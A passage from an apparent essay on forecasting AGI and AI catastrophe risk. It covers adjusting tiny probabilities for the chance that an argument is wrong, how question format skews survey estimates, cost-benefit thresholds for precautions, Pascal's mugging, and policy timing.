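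To estimate P(A), they divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. In the ten-step argument, the theory includes the idea that the brain's computation is a good guide to what AGI needs. The model consists of the ten steps and their probabilities, and the calculation is the multiplication, which is correct. Someone who is 90% confident in the theory, and 90% confident in the model if the theory holds, should give the whole argument 90% × 90%, or about 80%. If AGI would have a 30% chance when the argument fails, the result is

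0.4% × 80% + 30% × 20% = 0.3% + 6% = 6.3%

Nearly all of the 6.3% total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the ten steps look ten times less likely would lower the total only to 6.0%, so a sceptic would do better to show that the method is reliable. The table shows how the 0.4% changes under other assumptions.

| Trust in the argument | If the chance is 10% when it fails | If the chance is 30% when it fails |
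|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 15.2% |

Very confident predictions that AGI will arrive need the same correction. If a scenario argument implies a 99% chance of AGI, and a reader has 80% confidence in the argument and would otherwise estimate 50%, the combined estimate is about 89% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%). The chance that AGI does not arrive rises from 1% to about 11%. Moderate estimates change much less. If the reader has 80% confidence in an argument that implies 40% and would otherwise estimate 30%, the combined estimate is 38%.

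The fallback number has to come from evidence independent of the argument. For AGI by 2043, Davidson's base rates give roughly 10%, and the expert panel's 2026 forecasts imply about 28%. Both concern AI that can do cognitive work, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require capable robots and deployment on a huge scale, so 30% is a generous fallback for their target. The argument may also be only partly wrong. If the only error is in their estimate of the cost of running AGI, the other nine steps still give a probability of at most 2.5%. The 6.3% is therefore probably too high, but even 2% would be five times the published figure.

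A feared disaster can still be unlikely after this correction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the reasoning to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10^-40, but nobody's reasoning about a new experiment is reliable enough to justify a number that small. Even so, a mistake in a safety argument would not by itself make the Earth's destruction likely, and P(X given not A) could still be minute. For AGI, P(X given not A) is much larger, because many forecasters expect AGI for reasons unrelated to the argument that might fail.

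A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same estimate of the brain's computing power would give much less reassurance.

### How the question changes the answer

Another problem with people's estimates of small probabilities is that they depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

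In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, ranging from a coin toss (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, lower than before by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

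Readers of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about why the estimates in the follow-up differed. One thought that people asked for percentages tend to answer between 1% and 99%, the range they usually see. Another suspected that the examples had a larger effect, because several of them were extremely unlikely events. The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. One reader proposed an experiment that could, by showing some people the rare examples as percentages and others more ordinary examples as odds.

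*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports part of the first explanation. It reports that a 5% chance generally seems less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" may therefore give a smaller probability when using odds than when using percentages. This effect alone could hardly explain a factor of 600,000. The size of the numbers also matters, since "5 in 100" seems riskier than "1 in 20".

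The answers given in odds are not necessarily better than those given in percentages. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that a large asteroid impact has about a one-in-a-billion chance each year, or roughly 1 in 13 million between 2022 and 2100. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction from all causes is lower than that figure for asteroids alone, though it should also cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. People who gave that answer had probably not compared it with any particular danger, and those who answered 5% may not have either.

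Nobody in this comparison was an expert. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, the tournament experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 0.03%.

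Experts find the task hard too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked medical specialists for probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. When the specialists marked their estimates on a line from 0 to 1, they felt the line gave them little to go by, and they tended to space the marks to look neat. The researchers then asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which they found very hard because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. They also struggled to choose between imaginary lotteries, because the situations were so rare or so unethical. Forecasters of AI disasters face a harder task, because they have no past cases to picture.

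Several remedies look promising. The communication guide recommends expressing risks below 1% as frequencies, using the same denominator for every risk in a comparison, and giving each number in more than one format. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* proposed asking people first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then letting them narrow it down. The commenter also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise.

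*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 732 people, in which seeing an arbitrary number influenced participants less when they assigned probabilities to a range of possible values than when they gave a single average. This is encouraging for questions about dates, where a forecaster can spread probability over many years. It helps less with a yes-or-no question about a disaster, because a single probability already describes the whole distribution.

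A survey respondent who answers "1%" may mean that they would expect the event in about one of a hundred comparable cases, or may just mean "very unlikely" on a form that asks for percentages. The answer shows that the respondent was unwilling to write zero, but readers can't tell from the number alone which of the two they meant.

Checking very small probabilities against outcomes is slow because it takes many events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that simple rules scored well in the tournament, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. When such an event does not happen, the quadratic penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and practically zero for a forecast of 0.01%, so both score very well. Even if forecasts of 1% were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 independent events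 happened. About 300 such events would have to fail to happen, with no exceptions, to provide strong evidence that 1% was too high.

Most forecasts of the probability of transformative AI this century are in the tens of percent, where these difficulties are much less serious. The difficulties mainly affect forecasts of disasters and of transformative AI arriving very early.

### Why a small chance can justify action

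*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against refusing to act on numbers this doubtful, because risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, and doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers could point to physical evidence, whereas forecasts of AI disasters rest largely on judgement, but the paper considers this a difference of degree.

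The usual way to make the choice is to compare expected costs and benefits. Let p be the chance of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth buying if

p × r × L > C

so the lowest probability that justifies it is C / (r × L).

For example, in May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the expert panel for the probability of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the median expert's forecasts were as follows.

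| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

(The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold.)

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. If we value each life at $1 million, purely for illustration, and ignore all other damage, the loss is $800 trillion. A precaution that costs $8 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk is then worth buying if the probability is above

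$8 billion / (0.01 × $800 trillion) = 0.1%

Counting only disasters before the end of 2030, the result depends on which forecast is right.

| Chance of the disaster by 2030 | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.08 billion | −$7.9 billion |
| 0.08% (slow progress) | $6.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 1% (rapid progress) | $80 billion | +$72 billion |

Suppose a government does not know how fast AI will progress and treats every future without rapid progress as slow. The precaution is then worth its cost if rapid progress has at least about a 2% chance. A low probability of disaster, in a scenario that may itself be unlikely, can therefore justify spending billions. But the precaution would waste money if the experts wrote 1% only to mean "very unlikely" and would accept 1 in 100,000 on reflection.

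r is at least as uncertain as p. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters for probabilities under different policies, which would provide an estimate of r.

Decision-makers also have to divide spending between dangers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that humanity must survive all of them, so the chances of survival multiply. If one danger has a 50% chance of destroying humanity and another has a 10% chance, the chance of surviving both is 50% × 90%, or 45%. Cutting the larger risk by five percentage points raises this to 49.5%, while cutting the smaller one by the same amount raises it only to 47.5%. Elga and colleagues found that people often divide resources badly in such problems.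 When all the risks are small, how much risk each dollar removes matters more than which risk it reduces.

Forecasters consider some smaller-scale AI disasters likely enough that the case for preparing for them does not depend on telling a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. The median expert in the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, which puts the experts' overall probability by 2035 at about 31%.

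### When to prepare

Timing affects a decision even when the probability for the whole century stays the same. Suppose a country needs ten years to build a system for testing and controlling AGI. If it starts at the end of 2026, the panel's forecasts imply about a 16% chance that AGI arrives before the system is ready. If it waits until the end of 2040, the chance is 40%. But at 4% interest, waiting would cut the system's cost by 42% in today's terms, and the builders would know much more about the AI they had to control.

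A precaution that takes one year to put in place can wait for clearer evidence, but one that takes ten years often cannot. Sarma and colleagues give unemployment support as an example. A government can wait for job losses before paying people more, but it may first need years of legislation and administrative work to be able to pay them. They think security measures should be based on what AI can do in a laboratory, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it.

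### Tiny chances of vast stakes

If the stakes have no limit, a tiny probability of a large enough harm can dominate an expected value calculation. Suppose a stranger claims that a trillion trillion people will suffer unless you hand over $100. Even if you give the claim a one in a billion billion chance of being true, the expected number of victims is a million. If you hesitate, the stranger can claim more victims. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", and critics argue that reasoning about AI disasters is prone to it, because a terrible enough outcome would outweigh every ordinary concern.

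*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for governments, if the panel's 1% to 10% is even roughly right. It works less well for a single donor or researcher, who has to consider how much one contribution would change the outcome. If the whole field of AI safety could lower a 10% risk to 9.9%, and one person did a ten-thousandth of the work, that person's share of the reduction would be one in ten million. This is very small, but far larger than the stranger's one in a billion billion.

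Another reply is that the probability should fall as the claimed number of victims grows. The stranger can multiply that number by a thousand without any effort or new evidence. If we also think the larger claim is at least a thousand times less likely, the expected number of victims doesn't rise. We should apply the same reasoning to AI forecasts when someone multiplies a modest probability by trillions of future lives, because the existence of those lives is also uncertain.

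An action with a small chance of helping may also have a small chance of doing harm. Paying the stranger might encourage other fraudsters, and AI safety research might speed up dangerous AI. A huge value for L is a reason to act only if there is some evidence that the action is more likely to help than to harm.

Ignoring every probability below some limit would stop the stranger, but decisions would then depend on how finely a government divides up the dangers it faces. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it could ignore a thousand separate dangers of 1 in 100,000 each, although together they amount to a risk of about 1%.

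Ord and colleagues' correction makes the stranger's claim harder to dismiss, because it is a reason to avoid the extreme confidence needed to give the claim a probability of almost zero. The fallback number, the probability that applies if our reasoning is wrong, again resolves the problem. Even if we are wrong about the stranger, we have no independent reason to expect a trillion trillion victims. With AI, surveys, computing trends and observed progress provide independent reasons, although they support the arrival of powerful AI much more strongly than they support any particular disaster.

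### One probability, a range, or a plan for several futures

Putting one best probability into the formula is the simplest way to act, and it makes decisions consistent and lets critics see what would have to change to reverse them. But combining 0.08% and 1% into one figure hides how much the decision depends on the speed of AI progress, which governments can observe over the next few years.

A planner can instead keep the whole range of probabilities. The precaution is worth buying if they are all above the threshold, and not if they are all below it. In the example, the range of 0.08% to 1% spans the 0.1% threshold, so the planner needs a further rule. One option is to minimise the largest possible regret. Buying the precaution wastes $1.6 billion if the low figure is right, while refusing it gives up $72 billion if the high figure is right, so the planner should buy under this rule. Extending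 the range down to 0.001% raises the possible waste to $7.9 billion but does not change the decision.

This rule's weakness is that one extreme scenario can determine the decision. Anyone who gets a sufficiently bad possibility included in the range can justify almost any expense, just as the stranger could. Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of the claim that preparing too little always does more harm than preparing too much. The harms of too much preparation are real but harder to see. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice.

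Sarma and colleagues prefer plans that do reasonably well whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through methods unlike today's. For a government, this means hiring people who understand AI, learning to test new systems, tracking what they can do and building forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. Planners who choose measures like these should state when they expect powerful AI to arrive and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

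These plans still need probabilities, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include and how much protection in one of them is worth a loss in another. But the judgements can be rougher. Deciding whether to fund a testing laboratory that is useful in every scenario doesn't require choosing between 0.08% and 1%, but deciding whether to spend $8 billion on a precaution that helps only if progress is rapid does.

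The triggers are also hard to make work. Sarma and colleagues call for explicit triggers, yet warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones without a dramatic change in policy. The two recommendations are compatible if reaching a trigger leads to a review rather than a fixed response. But governments can easily ignore the result of a review, and in the fastest scenarios there may be no time for one. A sensible compromise would be to automate only cheap and reversible steps, such as extra testing.

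Governments may respond faster than that history suggests. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

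### Forecasts that change the future

Responses like these make AI harder to forecast than an asteroid, whose path does not depend on what astronomers expect. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example of a forecast that helped make itself true. Gordon Moore noticed a regular rate of improvement in computer chips, and the industry then planned around it. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not match that rate. A forecast that AGI is near can have the same effect by attracting money and talented researchers to AI, while one that it is far away can discourage both.

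Warnings can also reduce the risk they describe. If governments respond to a 10% forecast of disaster with precautions that halve the risk, the correct figure becomes 5%, and the forecasters will look too pessimistic even if they were right about what would have happened otherwise. Some of the panelists already allow for such a response. They doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity because they expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their low probability depends on governments reacting, so it would be too low if governments took it as a reason to relax.
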